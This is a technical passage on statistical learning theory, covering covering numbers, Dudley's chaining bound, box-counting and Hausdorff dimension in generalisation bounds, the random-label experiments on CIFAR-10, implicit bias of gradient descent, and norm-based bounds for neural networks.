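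In *Uniform and Empirical Covering Numbers*, Kakade also gives a direct argument that applies the union bound to the cover. That argument involves the population risk, so the rounded model must stay close to the original on every possible input. Symmetrisation with random signs removes the population risk, so only the $n$ sampled inputs matter and a cover in prediction space is enough for the Rademacher bound.

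### The unit ball

The simplest set to cover is the unit ball in $d$ dimensions, which contains every weight vector of length at most 1. A ball of radius $\varepsilon$ has $\varepsilon^d$ times the volume of the unit ball, so the covering number is at least $(1/\varepsilon)^d$.

For an upper limit, keep choosing points of the unit ball that are more than $\varepsilon$ apart until no more will fit. The chosen points form an $\varepsilon$-cover, since any point farther than $\varepsilon$ from all of them could still have been added. Balls of radius $\varepsilon/2$ around them do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius $1 + \varepsilon/2$. Dividing the volumes gives

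$$\left(\frac1\varepsilon\right)^d \le N(\varepsilon) \le \left(1+\frac2\varepsilon\right)^d \le \left(\frac3\varepsilon\right)^d \quad\text{for } \varepsilon \le 1.$$

The logarithm of the covering number is thus at most $d\ln(3/\varepsilon)$, or $5.7\,d$ at a resolution of 0.01. With $L = b = 1$ and 10,000 examples, the one-resolution bound takes these values.

| Number of weights $d$ | Limit on $\ln N(0.01)$ | Bound on the Rademacher complexity |
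|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 570 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 5,700 | 1.08 |
| 10,000 | 57,000 | 3.4 |

The complexity of a loss between 0 and 1 is at most 0.5, so at this resolution the bound becomes vacuous at about 210 weights.

Much of this comes from the method, as linear models show. If the inputs have length at most 1 and the loss is 1-Lipschitz in the output, the loss is also 1-Lipschitz in the weights, so the table applies. But the norm argument from the previous section gives a complexity of at most $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$ for every $d$. The covering bound is much looser because the Lipschitz condition allows for the worst direction in which the weights could move. In 10,000 dimensions, moving the weights by 0.5 in a random direction typically changes the output on a given input by only about 0.005, yet a cover at resolution 0.01 counts the old and new weights as different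 models.

### Chaining: adding up the resolutions

The one-resolution bound is loose even in prediction space because its proof applies Massart's lemma to a long list of functions and treats each as if it were as large as $b$. Most functions in a fine cover differ only slightly from others in it, so their signed sums are nearly equal. Richard Dudley's chaining method uses this similarity to tighten the bound.

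Let $D$ be the largest distance between two functions in the class, measured in prediction space. Take covers at resolutions $\varepsilon_j = D/2^j$, halving each time, and let $f_j$ be the member of the $j$-th cover closest to $f$. Starting from $f_0 = 0$, write $f$ as a sum of corrections:

$$f = (f - f_m) + \sum_{j=1}^m (f_j - f_{j-1}).$$

The correction $f_j - f_{j-1}$ has root-mean-square size at most $\varepsilon_j + \varepsilon_{j-1} = 3\varepsilon_j$, because both functions are close to $f$. The number of possible corrections at level $j$ is at most $N(\varepsilon_j)N(\varepsilon_{j-1}) \le N(\varepsilon_j)^2$. Massart's lemma still holds with the root-mean-square size in place of the maximum, so level $j$ adds at most $6\varepsilon_j\sqrt{\ln N(\varepsilon_j)/n}$ to the complexity. Coarse levels have large corrections but few of them, while fine levels have many corrections, all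 tiny. Adding the levels and comparing the sum with an integral gives Dudley's bound,

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}_S \;\le\; 12\int_0^D \sqrt{\frac{\ln N(\varepsilon)}{n}}\;d\varepsilon.$$

Some classes are so large that the integral diverges near zero. For these classes, Kakade's *Dudley's Theorem and Packing Numbers* stops the chain at a resolution $\alpha$, which gives a bound of $4\alpha$ plus 12 times the integral from $\alpha$ upwards.

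Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, gave the first proof of Dudley's theorem in Lean 4. People planned the proofs and an AI agent wrote them. The work uncovered assumptions that the standard textbooks don't state.

Wu illustrates the gain with the class of non-decreasing functions from the real line to the interval $[0,1]$. Rounding such a function to multiples of $\varepsilon$ turns it into a staircase with at most $1/\varepsilon$ steps, and each step can occur at any of the $n$ sampled inputs, so there are roughly $n^{1/\varepsilon}$ staircases. The best single resolution gives a complexity bound of order $(\ln n/n)^{1/3}$. Chaining improves this to $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$, so the slower rate came from the proof rather than the class. The improved bound is close to the $1/\sqrt n$ that even a class of two constant functions requires.

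Dudley's integral has the better rate but a large constant. At 10,000 examples, it gives 0.73 for this class, while the best single resolution gives 0.23. The integral gives the smaller value only beyond about 17 million examples.

For the unit ball, chaining removes the $\ln n$ factor from the rate. The one-resolution bound has a term $\sqrt{2d\ln(3/\varepsilon)/n}$, and $\varepsilon$ must shrink as $n$ grows, so its rate is $\sqrt{d\ln n/n}$. Chaining uses the integral of $\sqrt{\ln(3/\varepsilon)}$ from 0 to 1, which is about 1.42, and gives a complexity of at most $17\sqrt{d/n}$. This still depends on $d$, so chaining cannot make the bound useful for a ball with as many dimensions as examples.

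### Box-counting dimension

The covering number of the unit ball grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^d$, so the exponent is the dimension of the space. We can read off such an exponent for any bounded set, even one that is not smooth. The box-counting dimension, or Minkowski dimension, is

$$\dim_B W = \lim_{\varepsilon\to0}\frac{\ln N(\varepsilon)}{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

If the ratio keeps fluctuating, bounds use the upper box-counting dimension, which is the largest value the ratio keeps returning to. A single point has dimension 0, a line segment 1 and a filled square 2.

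The Cantor set has a dimension between those of a point and a line segment. It is what remains of the interval from 0 to 1 after deleting the middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on for ever. After $k$ rounds there are $2^k$ pieces of length $3^{-k}$, and a cover at that resolution needs one set per piece. *Visual metrics on boundaries of hyperbolic spaces* (2025) computes the dimension as $\ln 2^k/\ln 3^k = \ln 2/\ln 3$, or about 0.63. After ten rounds, 1,024 pieces cover the set, whereas the full interval would need 59,049 of the same length.

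A set in a high-dimensional space can be full of holes and still have a large fractal dimension. If each of 10,000 weights could take any value in the Cantor set, the set of possible weight vectors would contain no ball, but its dimension would be about 6,300.

The limit in the definition also discards information. A ball of radius $B$ has a covering number between $(B/\varepsilon)^d$ and $(3B/\varepsilon)^d$. Dividing the logarithm by $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ and letting $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero gives $d$ for every $B$. The dimension is therefore unaffected by the constraint on the norm, which alone kept the bound for linear models below 1.

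### Hausdorff dimension and the rational numbers

Hausdorff dimension, which is older, allows the covering sets to have different sizes. For a number $s \ge 0$, cover the set with pieces no larger than some size limit, chosen to make the sum of the $s$-th powers of their diameters as small as possible. Then let the size limit go to zero. The Hausdorff dimension is the value of $s$ above which this smallest sum tends to zero and below which it does not.

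The two dimensions agree for the Cantor set but differ as much as they can, for a subset of the line, on the rational numbers between 0 and 1. Every interval contains rationals, so covering them with equal intervals of length $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon$ intervals, and the box-counting dimension is 1. But the rationals can be listed as $q_1, q_2, q_3, \dots$, and we can cover $q_k$ with an interval of length $\delta/2^k$. The $s$-th powers of these lengths sum to $\delta^s/(2^s-1)$, which tends to zero with $\delta$ for every $s > 0$, so the Hausdorff dimension is 0.

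The same argument gives every countable set Hausdorff dimension 0, but box-counting dimension depends on how the points are arranged. *On the intersections of homogeneous self-similar sets with their translates in $\mathbb{R}^{n}$* (2026) gives the sequence $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \dots$ as an example with box-counting dimension one half. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026) state in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* that the Hausdorff dimension never exceeds the box-counting dimension, which never exceeds $d$.

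Box-counting dimension is a safer choice than Hausdorff dimension for studying generalisation. Consider a model with one weight, which can be any rational between 0 and 1 in one class and any real number in that interval in another. If the loss varies continuously with the weight, both classes have the same worst-case gap, because rationals come arbitrarily close to every real number. Box-counting dimension is 1 for both classes, whereas Hausdorff dimension is 0 for the rational class and 1 for the real class. The proof of the one-resolution bound also needs a finite cover of a single radius, and box-counting dimension measures how the size of such a cover grows as the radius shrinks.

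### The dimension bound for a fixed set

The definition of the dimension says that, for any tolerance $\tau > 0$, there is a resolution $\varepsilon_0$ below which

$$\ln N(\varepsilon) \le (\dim_B W + \tau)\,\ln(1/\varepsilon).$$

Substituting this into the one-resolution bound gives, for every $\varepsilon < \varepsilon_0$,

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}_S \;\le\; L\varepsilon + b\sqrt{\frac{2(\dim_B W + \tau)\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{n}}.$$

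If $1/\sqrt n$ is below $\varepsilon_0$, we can set $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt n$, and the bound becomes $L/\sqrt n + b\sqrt{(\dim_B W + \tau)\ln n/n}$. Leroux and colleagues present a version that Şimşekli and colleagues proved in 2020. That version uses a resolution of $1/(L\sqrt n)$, which puts $L$ inside the logarithm, and it holds only for sufficiently large $n$.

The Lipschitz condition is a serious restriction for neural networks. Dupuis, Deligiannidis and Simsekli (2023), in *Generalization Bounds using Data-Dependent Fractal Dimensions*, point out that the Lipschitz constant of a fully connected network typically grows exponentially with its depth. They avoid it by measuring the distance between two models as the average absolute difference of their losses on the training examples. Let $\dim_S W$ be the upper box-counting dimension of a fixed closed set $W$ under this distance, and let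 the loss be continuous and bounded by $b$. For any sample size $n$ and any positive $\tau$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$, there is a threshold $\varepsilon_0 > 0$ such that, with probability at least $1 - 2\delta - \gamma$, every $\varepsilon < \varepsilon_0$ satisfies

$$\sup_{w\in W}\big(R(w) - \hat R_S(w)\big) \;\le\; 2b\sqrt{\frac{4(\dim_S W + \tau)\ln(1/\varepsilon) + 9\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} + 2\varepsilon.$$

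The extra failure probability $\gamma$ arises because the distance depends on the sample. On some samples, the ratio in the definition of the dimension may take a very long time to settle, so the theorem excludes a fraction $\gamma$ of samples. The threshold may also depend on $n$. Dupuis and colleagues note that setting $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt n$ also requires assuming that the ratio settles equally fast for all sample sizes, and that the resulting bound is asymptotic.

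The condition that $\varepsilon$ be small enough can be very demanding, because it depends on the radius of the set even though the dimension does not. A ball of radius 10 in weight space has a covering number of at least $(10/\varepsilon)^d$. With a tolerance of $0.1d$, the inequality $\ln N(\varepsilon) \le 1.1\,d\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ therefore cannot hold until $\varepsilon$ is at most $10^{-10}$. Setting $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt n$ would then require at least $10^{20}$ examples.

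For networks stored on a computer, the bound is no better than counting the settings of the weights. With 32-bit weights the class is finite and so has dimension 0, but this doesn't make the complexity term small. At resolutions coarser than the spacing between its points, the class has the same covering number as a solid region. Once $\varepsilon$ is small enough for the theorem to apply, $\tau\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ is at least as large as $\ln N(\varepsilon)$, which by then is the logarithm of the full count, about $22.2\,d$.

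Covering numbers also give a lower bound on the largest gap. Dupuis and colleagues show that, with high probability, the largest absolute gap in the set is at least a constant times $\varepsilon\sqrt{\ln N(\varepsilon)/(n\ln n)}$, minus a term of order $b/\sqrt n$, where the covering number uses the distance between losses. A set with many models whose losses differ clearly on the sample therefore contains models with a large gap, though they note that the bound can be negative, in which case it gives no information. No such result holds for covers in weight space, as the linear example shows.

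### Why a whole parameter space has dimension $d$

Suppose $W$ contains a ball of radius $r$, however small. Any $\varepsilon$-cover of $W$ also covers that ball, so comparing volumes gives $N(\varepsilon) \ge (r/\varepsilon)^d$. Hence

$$\frac{\ln N(\varepsilon)}{\ln(1/\varepsilon)} \;\ge\; d\left(1 - \frac{\ln(1/r)}{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}\right),$$

and the right-hand side tends to $d$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. With $r$ equal to one millionth the convergence is slower, but the limit is the same.

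The dimension cannot exceed $d$ either, because a bounded set lies inside some large ball. A subset can still have a larger covering number than the set that contains it. One ball of radius 1 covers a disc of radius 1, but covering only the disc's edge takes three, because their centres must lie on the edge. However, *Generative Adversarial Learning from Deterministic Processes* (2026) proves that the covering number of a subset at $\varepsilon$ is at most that of the whole set at $\varepsilon/2$. Halving the radius does not change the limit, so a subset never has a larger dimension than the set that contains it.

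The usual hypothesis class for a network is every weight vector within some norm limit. This class contains a ball, so its fractal dimension is the number of weights, and the bound is another way of counting them. For the Inception network with 1,649,402 weights and 50,000 training images, setting $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt n$ in the bound on the average worst-case gap gives about 18.9, even without the tolerance and the Lipschitz term. Counting 32-bit settings gave 19.1. The two values are close partly by coincidence. The cover allows about 7.8 bits for each weight instead of 32, but symmetrisation loosens the bound by about as much as this tightens it.

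A smaller dimension requires a thinner set. If an engineer chose a ten-dimensional plane through weight space before seeing any data and trained only within it, the class would have dimension 10, and the same calculation would give 0.047. That figure would apply only to this restricted class.

An optimiser that can change all 1.6 million weights may also visit only a thin set, but the location of that set depends on the training sample. Dupuis and colleagues note that the proof for fixed sets does not carry over to this case, and their extension adds a term for how strongly the set depends on the data.

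## Where the optimisation algorithm drops out of the proof

Finite classes, Rademacher complexity and covering numbers all enter the argument at the same point, just after the step that replaces the gap of the trained model $\hat w$ with the worst-case gap over the class:

$$R(\hat w) \;\le\; \hat R_S(\hat w) + \Phi(S), \qquad \Phi(S) = \sup_{w\in H}\big(R(w) - \hat R_S(w)\big).$$

The proof first bounds the gap of $\hat w$ by $\Phi(S)$, the supremum of the gap over the class $H$. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, call this step a "trivial inequality". It uses only one fact about training, that $\hat w$ belongs to $H$. The gap of $\hat w$ changes with the step size, the batch order and the stopping time, but $\Phi(S)$ depends only on the data and $H$. McDiarmid's inequality, the ghost sample, the random signs and the covers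 are all applied later, to $\Phi(S)$, so the step size does not enter the rest of the proof.

The training error $\hat R_S(\hat w)$ remains on the right-hand side, and it does depend on the algorithm. Two runs that stop at different training errors therefore get different bounds on population risk, but the same bound on the generalisation gap. If both runs reach zero training error, their population risk bounds are identical too.

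Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) review the main families of bounds in *Generalization bounds for deep learning* and find that VC and Rademacher bounds are "only dependent on the algorithm via the hypothesis class". They list sensitivity to the optimiser among seven requirements for a good theory of generalisation, and concede that their own marginal-likelihood bound does not meet that requirement either.

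The inequality is tight for the worst possible algorithm. For each sample, some model in $H$ reaches the supremum or comes arbitrarily close to it, and the rule that returns this model is itself an algorithm, since it maps samples to models. The average of $\Phi(S)$ is therefore the largest average gap that any algorithm with outputs in $H$ can have or approach. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) gives an example at the other extreme, an algorithm that ignores the data and always returns the same model $h_0$. By Hoeffding's inequality, its training error is an excellent estimate of its population risk, yet a class-level bound on its gap is as large as the bound for the worst algorithm.

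### The cost in a case with exact answers

Estimating the mean of a Gaussian is simple enough that we can compute both sides of the inequality. Each example $z_i$ is a vector drawn from $N(\mu, I_d)$, so its $d$ coordinates are independent, with means given by $\mu$ and variance 1. The model is a guess $w$ at the mean, and the loss is half the squared distance between $w$ and the example, $\ell(w,z) = \tfrac12\|w-z\|^2$.

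The gradient of the empirical risk is $w - \bar z$, where $\bar z$ is the sample mean. Gradient descent from $w_0 = 0$ therefore moves a fraction $\eta$ of the remaining distance towards $\bar z$ at every step, and

$$w_t = c_t\,\bar z, \qquad c_t = 1 - (1-\eta)^t.$$

To find the gap of any $w$, expand the squares in both risks. The term $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$ appears in each and cancels, leaving

$$R(w) - \hat R_S(w) = w\cdot(\bar z - \mu) + \tfrac12\Big(\|\mu\|^2 + d - \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|z_i\|^2\Big).$$

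The second term does not involve $w$ and averages to zero over samples. Substituting $w_t = c_t\bar z$ into the first gives an expected gap of $c_t\,\mathbb{E}\|\bar z-\mu\|^2$. Each of the $d$ coordinates of $\bar z$ has variance $1/n$, so the expected gap after $t$ steps is

$$\frac{c_t\,d}{n}.$$

As $t$ grows, $c_t$ tends to 1 and GD approaches the ERM, which is the sample mean. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (Bu, Zou and Veeravalli, 2019) gives the exact value for the sample mean as $2d/n$ for unit variance. This is twice the limit here because the paper doesn't halve the squared distance, so the two results agree.

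For the class-level value, let $H$ be the ball of all $w$ with length at most $B$. The largest value of $w\cdot(\bar z-\mu)$ over the ball is $B\|\bar z-\mu\|$, which occurs when $w$ points in the direction of the estimation error $\bar z-\mu$. The expected worst-case gap is therefore $B\,\mathbb{E}\|\bar z-\mu\|$, or about $B\sqrt{d/n}$.

Let $d=100$, $n=1{,}000$, $\|\mu\|=5$ and $B=10$, so the ball easily contains every point GD visits. The last column of the table gives the excess risk, which is the expected population risk minus its lowest possible value and equals $\tfrac12\big((1-c_t)^2\|\mu\|^2 + c_t^2 d/n\big)$.

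| Step size and number of steps | $c_t$ | Expected gap of GD | Expected worst-case gap | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, one step | 0.100 | 0.010 | 3.15 | 10.13 |
| 0.01, ten steps | 0.096 | 0.010 | 3.15 | 10.22 |
| 0.1, ten steps | 0.651 | 0.065 | 3.15 | 1.54 |
| 0.1, in the limit | 1 | 0.100 | 3.15 | 0.05 |

The class-level value of 3.15 is about 315 times the true gap after one step and 32 times the gap in the limit. A better complexity measure could not reduce it, because it is already the exact expected worst-case gap, with no slack from random signs or covers. The excess comes entirely from taking the supremum over the ball. The worst-case weights point along the estimation error, while GD's weights point along $\bar z$, which is mostly signal and nearly at right angles to the error.

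However, a model with a small gap can still be poor. After one step, GD has the smallest gap in the table, but its population risk is far above the optimum because it has barely begun to fit the data. To choose a stopping time, we would need to know both the gap and the training error.

The worst model in this example also fits the sample badly, with a training loss on average about 59 above the minimum, so no sensible optimiser would return it. A bound restricted to models with low training error, such as one based on local Rademacher complexity, would exclude it. This restriction doesn't help with large neural networks, because many of the models in their classes that generalise badly fit the training data perfectly.

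### Random labels

The best-known evidence for this comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard networks with SGD on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, both with the true labels and with every label replaced by one of the ten classes drawn at random. They kept the step-size schedule and other settings the same. The figures below, in per cent, are for networks trained without weight decay or data augmentation, two common safeguards against overfitting.

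| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

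Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true labels. The networks also fitted images of pure Gaussian noise. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network matched 95.2 per cent of the random labels. Weight decay did not prevent memorisation in Inception or in the fully connected networks, although AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random labels.

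Fitting random labels is very close to what Rademacher complexity measures. Zhang and colleagues used ten classes instead of two signs, but they say that the same observations hold for binary problems and conclude that the complexity of these network classes should be about 1, the maximum. A search may miss the best function, but if it finds one that matches every sign, the supremum for that list of signs must be at its maximum. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) still uses the ability to fit random labels as a practical substitute for the exact complexity, which is intractable for modern networks.

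For some networks, the maximum follows from a proof. Zhang and colleagues show that a network with one hidden layer can produce any list of outputs on $n$ distinct inputs of $p$ numbers each, using $2n+p$ weights. The construction has three steps:

1. Choose a direction along which the inputs have different projections $x_1 < x_2 < \dots < x_n$. This uses $p$ weights, which all the hidden units share.
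2. Give hidden unit $j$ the output $\max(x - b_j, 0)$, with thresholds placed so that $b_1 < x_1 < b_2 < x_2 < \dots < b_n < x_n$. Only unit 1 is active on the first input, only units 1 and 2 on the second, and so on.
3. Choose the output weight of unit 1 to get the first input right, then that of unit 2 to correct the second input, and continue to the last.

A two-layer ReLU network with 102,352 weights can fit any labelling of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which Zhang and colleagues cropped to 2,352 numbers each. The class of classifiers that take the sign of such a network's output therefore has an empirical Rademacher complexity of exactly 1 on those images. For the zero-one loss, the bound on the generalisation gap is then at least 1 and therefore vacuous.

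In the experiment, the small Inception network had a generalisation gap of 0.14 with true labels and 0.90 with random labels. Any bound that depends only on the class and the images has the same value in both cases, so it must be at least 0.90 to hold with random labels.

But the optimiser was the same in both runs, so a bound that depended on SGD and its step size but not on the labels would also have to be at least 0.90. Zhang and colleagues make this argument against uniform stability, a form of algorithmic stability that must hold for every possible sample. The experiment therefore shows that the class contains models that memorise, and that a useful bound must depend on the labels. It doesn't separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the data.

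Gastpar and colleagues proved a general limit on generalisation bounds. When the number of training examples is at most half the VC dimension, any method that estimates population risk from only the training sample and the trained model is off by about 1/8 or more for many combinations of algorithm and distribution, even when some model in the class makes no errors. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about which neural-network bounds the theorem covers.

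Knowing the algorithm removes part of this limit, as the constant algorithm shows, but not all of it. Gastpar and colleagues also consider parity functions, which indicate whether a fixed subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. If an algorithm can learn a suitable family of these functions from few examples, no estimate of its population risk is accurate to within 1/4 for every distribution. Gastpar and colleagues recommend bounds for specific combinations of algorithm and distribution.

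Changing the training rule can change the result of the random-label test even when the architecture stays the same. *Generalization by Recognizing Confusion* (2020) applied the test to self-adaptive training, which gradually adjusts the training labels using the model's own predictions. These models could not fit random labels, and their measured ability to fit them appeared to approach zero as the training set grew. The paper suggests that bounding this smaller complexity would lead to a proof of generalisation. Such a proof would have to handle a set of models that depends on the training sample.

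### Implicit bias: which of the perfect fits training finds

When many models fit the training data perfectly, the ERM is not unique, and the optimiser determines which one we get. The standard example is linear regression with $d$ weights and $n < d$ training inputs. Let the rows of the matrix $X$ be the inputs and let $y$ hold the targets. If the inputs are linearly independent, $Xw = y$ has infinitely many solutions, all with zero training loss.

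The gradient of the squared loss on one example is a multiple of that example's input $x_i$. Starting from $w_0 = 0$, GD and SGD can therefore only reach combinations of the training inputs, which have the form $w = X^\top\alpha$. If the run converges to a perfect fit, then $XX^\top\alpha = y$, and this equation has exactly one solution. Any other perfect fit has the form $w+u$ with $Xu = 0$. Since $w\cdot u = \alpha\cdot Xu = 0$, the two parts are perpendicular and

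$$\|w+u\|^2 = \|w\|^2 + \|u\|^2.$$

GD from zero thus finds the perfect fit with the smallest norm, although nothing in the loss rewards a small norm.

A linear model with the single training input $(1,2)$ and target 5 is fitted exactly by every weight vector $(1+2s,\; 2-s)$, where $s$ is any number. Gradient descent from the origin moves along the direction $(1,2)$ and ends at $s=0$. The other fits predict $1+2s$ for the new input $(1,0)$, so if the true weights are $(1,2)$, their error on it grows without limit as $s$ grows. The worst-case generalisation gap over all weight vectors is therefore infinite, even if the class is restricted to perfect fits.

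GD's solution also depends on its starting point. GD started at $(5,0)$ does not move, because that vector already fits the example. In general, by the same perpendicularity argument, GD finds the perfect fit closest to where it starts, so the small norm comes from starting at zero. Rademacher complexity does not inherently favour small norms either. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that adding the same fixed function to every model in a class leaves its complexity unchanged, so a ball around $(5,0)$ has the same complexity as an equally large ball around the origin.

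This suggests measuring complexity only over a ball just large enough to contain the minimum-norm fit. Ebtekar and colleagues complete a proof that even this can fail. In one high-dimensional regression problem where learning is possible, the expected worst-case gap over that ball grows without limit.

A smaller norm also does not reliably predict better test performance. Zhang and colleagues computed the minimum-norm fit for a kernel model on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and it misclassified 1.2 per cent of the test images without added regularisation. Preprocessing the images with wavelets raised the norm from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error to 0.6 per cent.

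*How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) reviews known results on the forms implicit bias takes in other problems. In linear classification with separable classes and a loss such as cross-entropy, the weights converge in direction to the classifier with the largest margin. In regression, a single neuron with a strictly increasing activation still follows the minimum-norm rule. That rule can fail for ReLU, which is flat for negative inputs, and researchers have found a counterexample with only three data points.

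The step size can also determine which minimum GD reaches. Near a minimum, each step multiplies the remaining distance along a direction with curvature $\lambda$ by about $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, this factor exceeds 1 in absolute value and the weights move away. *Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent* (2026) states for a broad family of losses that, for almost every step size and starting point, GD can converge only to points where no curvature exceeds $2/\eta$. A step size of 0.1, for example, rules out minima with curvature above 20. In linear regression, this limit doesn't favour one perfect fit over another, because they all have the same curvature.

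### What the bound still guarantees

A bound that leaves out the optimiser holds for every optimiser. *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces* (2026) describes uniform convergence as a "for all" guarantee and notes that a particular algorithm may do better than the guarantee. An engineer can change the step size, restart from another seed or stop the run by eye, and the same bound covers the result. In the Gaussian example, the value of 3.15 also covers an adversarial rule that returns the worst model in the ball.

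In binary classification, the guarantee is also close to the best possible if we make no assumption about the distribution. Let $v$ be the VC dimension and $\tau$ the lowest population error in the class. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024) set out the known results in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*. When $\tau$ can be any value, every ERM has an error of at most $\tau$ plus a term of order $\sqrt{(v+\ln(1/\delta))/n}$, and no algorithm can improve this term by more than a constant factor for all distributions. When $\tau=0$, every ERM has an error at most of order $(v\ln(n/v)+\ln(1/\delta))/n$. The best algorithms remove the factor $\ln(n/v)$, which is about 7 for $v=10$ and $n=10{,}000$.

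Between these two cases, Hanneke and colleagues prove that ERM loses a factor of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\tau)}$, or about 2.1 when $\tau$ is 1 per cent, as does any algorithm that must return a member of the class. Their proof uses a class in which every classifier outputs $-1$ on exactly $v$ points, while the correct output is $+1$ everywhere. An algorithm confined to the class must be wrong on $v$ points and has to guess which points are rare, whereas one that can return a classifier outside the class could output $+1$ everywhere.

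*An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) removes the remaining logarithms with an algorithm that can return classifiers outside the class. The constant in its guarantee is 200 million, so the result settles the rate, but the bound is of no numerical use.

These results mean that, for the hardest distributions, the choice among ERMs changes the guaranteed error by at most a logarithmic factor. They don't compare two optimisers on the same photographs. When $v$ is larger than $n$, the guarantee is vacuous for every algorithm. The hardest distribution can also change as the sample grows. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) restates the known result that, for some classes, the best achievable error falls exponentially with $n$ if the distribution stays fixed.

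Ebtekar and colleagues note that in binary classification, a class is learnable for all distributions exactly when uniform convergence holds. This close link is special to binary classification, and they list multiclass classification and high-dimensional linear regression among the settings where learning can succeed without uniform convergence. Convex optimisation, which a later section covers, includes problems where one ERM generalises and another does not.

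The algorithm can also enter the proof indirectly, through the choice of class. Weight decay penalises large weights, which acts like a limit on the norm and so gives a smaller ball and lower complexity. Valle-Pérez and Louis describe a more general method, in which the class $H(S)$ may depend on the sample as long as it contains whatever the algorithms under study would return. For example, $H(S)$ can be the set of largest-margin classifiers for $S$. The proof must then account for the dependence on the sample.

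One way to allow for choosing the class after training is to list the possible classes in advance. For example, we can fix balls of radius 1, 2, 3 and so on before seeing the data, and after training use the smallest one that contains the final weights. This loosens the bound only slightly, as choosing a margin after training does. Two runs with different step sizes then get the same bound on the gap unless the smallest balls containing their final weights differ.

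## Norm-based bounds for neural networks, where the algorithm counts only through the final weights

For a linear model whose weight vector has length at most $B$, the Rademacher complexity is at most $BR/\sqrt n$, where $R$ is the largest input length and $n$ is the number of training examples. Similar bounds hold for neural networks when the norm of each layer is limited. The limits can be chosen after training, so the bound depends on the weights that the optimiser returned. The step size and the stopping time affect the bound only by changing those weights.

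### From norm balls to the norm of the trained weights

A fully connected network with $K$ layers computes

$$f_w(x) = W_K\,\varphi\big(W_{K-1}\,\varphi(\cdots\varphi(W_1x))\big).$$

Here $W_j$ is the matrix of weights in layer $j$, and $\varphi$ is an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The depth is $K$, and the width $h$ is the largest number of units in a layer. The bounds use the Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $W$, and the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which multiplying by $W$ can lengthen a vector.

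Multiplying $W_1$ by 10 and dividing $W_2$ by 10 leaves every output of a ReLU network unchanged. This rescaling changes the sum of the squared weights but not the product of the layer norms, so most bounds use the product $P(w) = \prod_j \|W_j\|_F$.

Suppose a theorem covers all networks with $P(w) \le B$, for a limit $B$ fixed in advance, and bounds their gap by $cB/\sqrt n$ plus the usual square-root term. Nobody knows $P(w)$ before training, so we again list the classes in advance. We apply the theorem to $B = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ and allow the $k$-th application a failure probability of $\delta/(k(k+1))$. These probabilities add up to $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ all the bounds hold together. After training, we round $P(w)$ up to the next whole number and get, for every $w$ at once,

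$$R(w) - \hat R_S(w) \;\le\; \frac{c\,(P(w)+1)}{\sqrt n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\big((P(w)+1)(P(w)+2)/\delta\big)}{2n}}.$$

Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, use a bound of this kind for a network with one hidden layer. For inputs of length 1, a norm of 100, 13,007 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the union bound over radii raises the square-root term from 0.036 to 0.067. The norm has a much larger effect, because it makes the first term $4 \times 101/\sqrt{13{,}007}$, or about 3.5.

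In classification, multiplying the last layer by 10 multiplies every output by 10 without changing any prediction. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) points out that a norm is therefore meaningless under the zero-one loss unless we also account for the scale of the outputs. The margin accounts for it. With several classes, the margin is the output for the correct class minus the largest other output, so it grows in proportion to the outputs. A margin bound replaces the training error with the share of training examples whose margin is at most $\gamma$, and replaces $P(w)$ with $P(w)/\gamma$. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* explains that a bound that divides by the margin but omits the norms is invalid, because scaling up the weights could make it as small as we like.

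### Peeling off one layer at a time

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, bounded the Rademacher complexity by reducing a network with $K$ layers to one with $K-1$. Take the class of networks with one output and $\|W_j\|_F \le B_j$. For a given list of signs, the best last layer points in the direction of the signed sum of the hidden outputs, as in the linear calculation. Therefore

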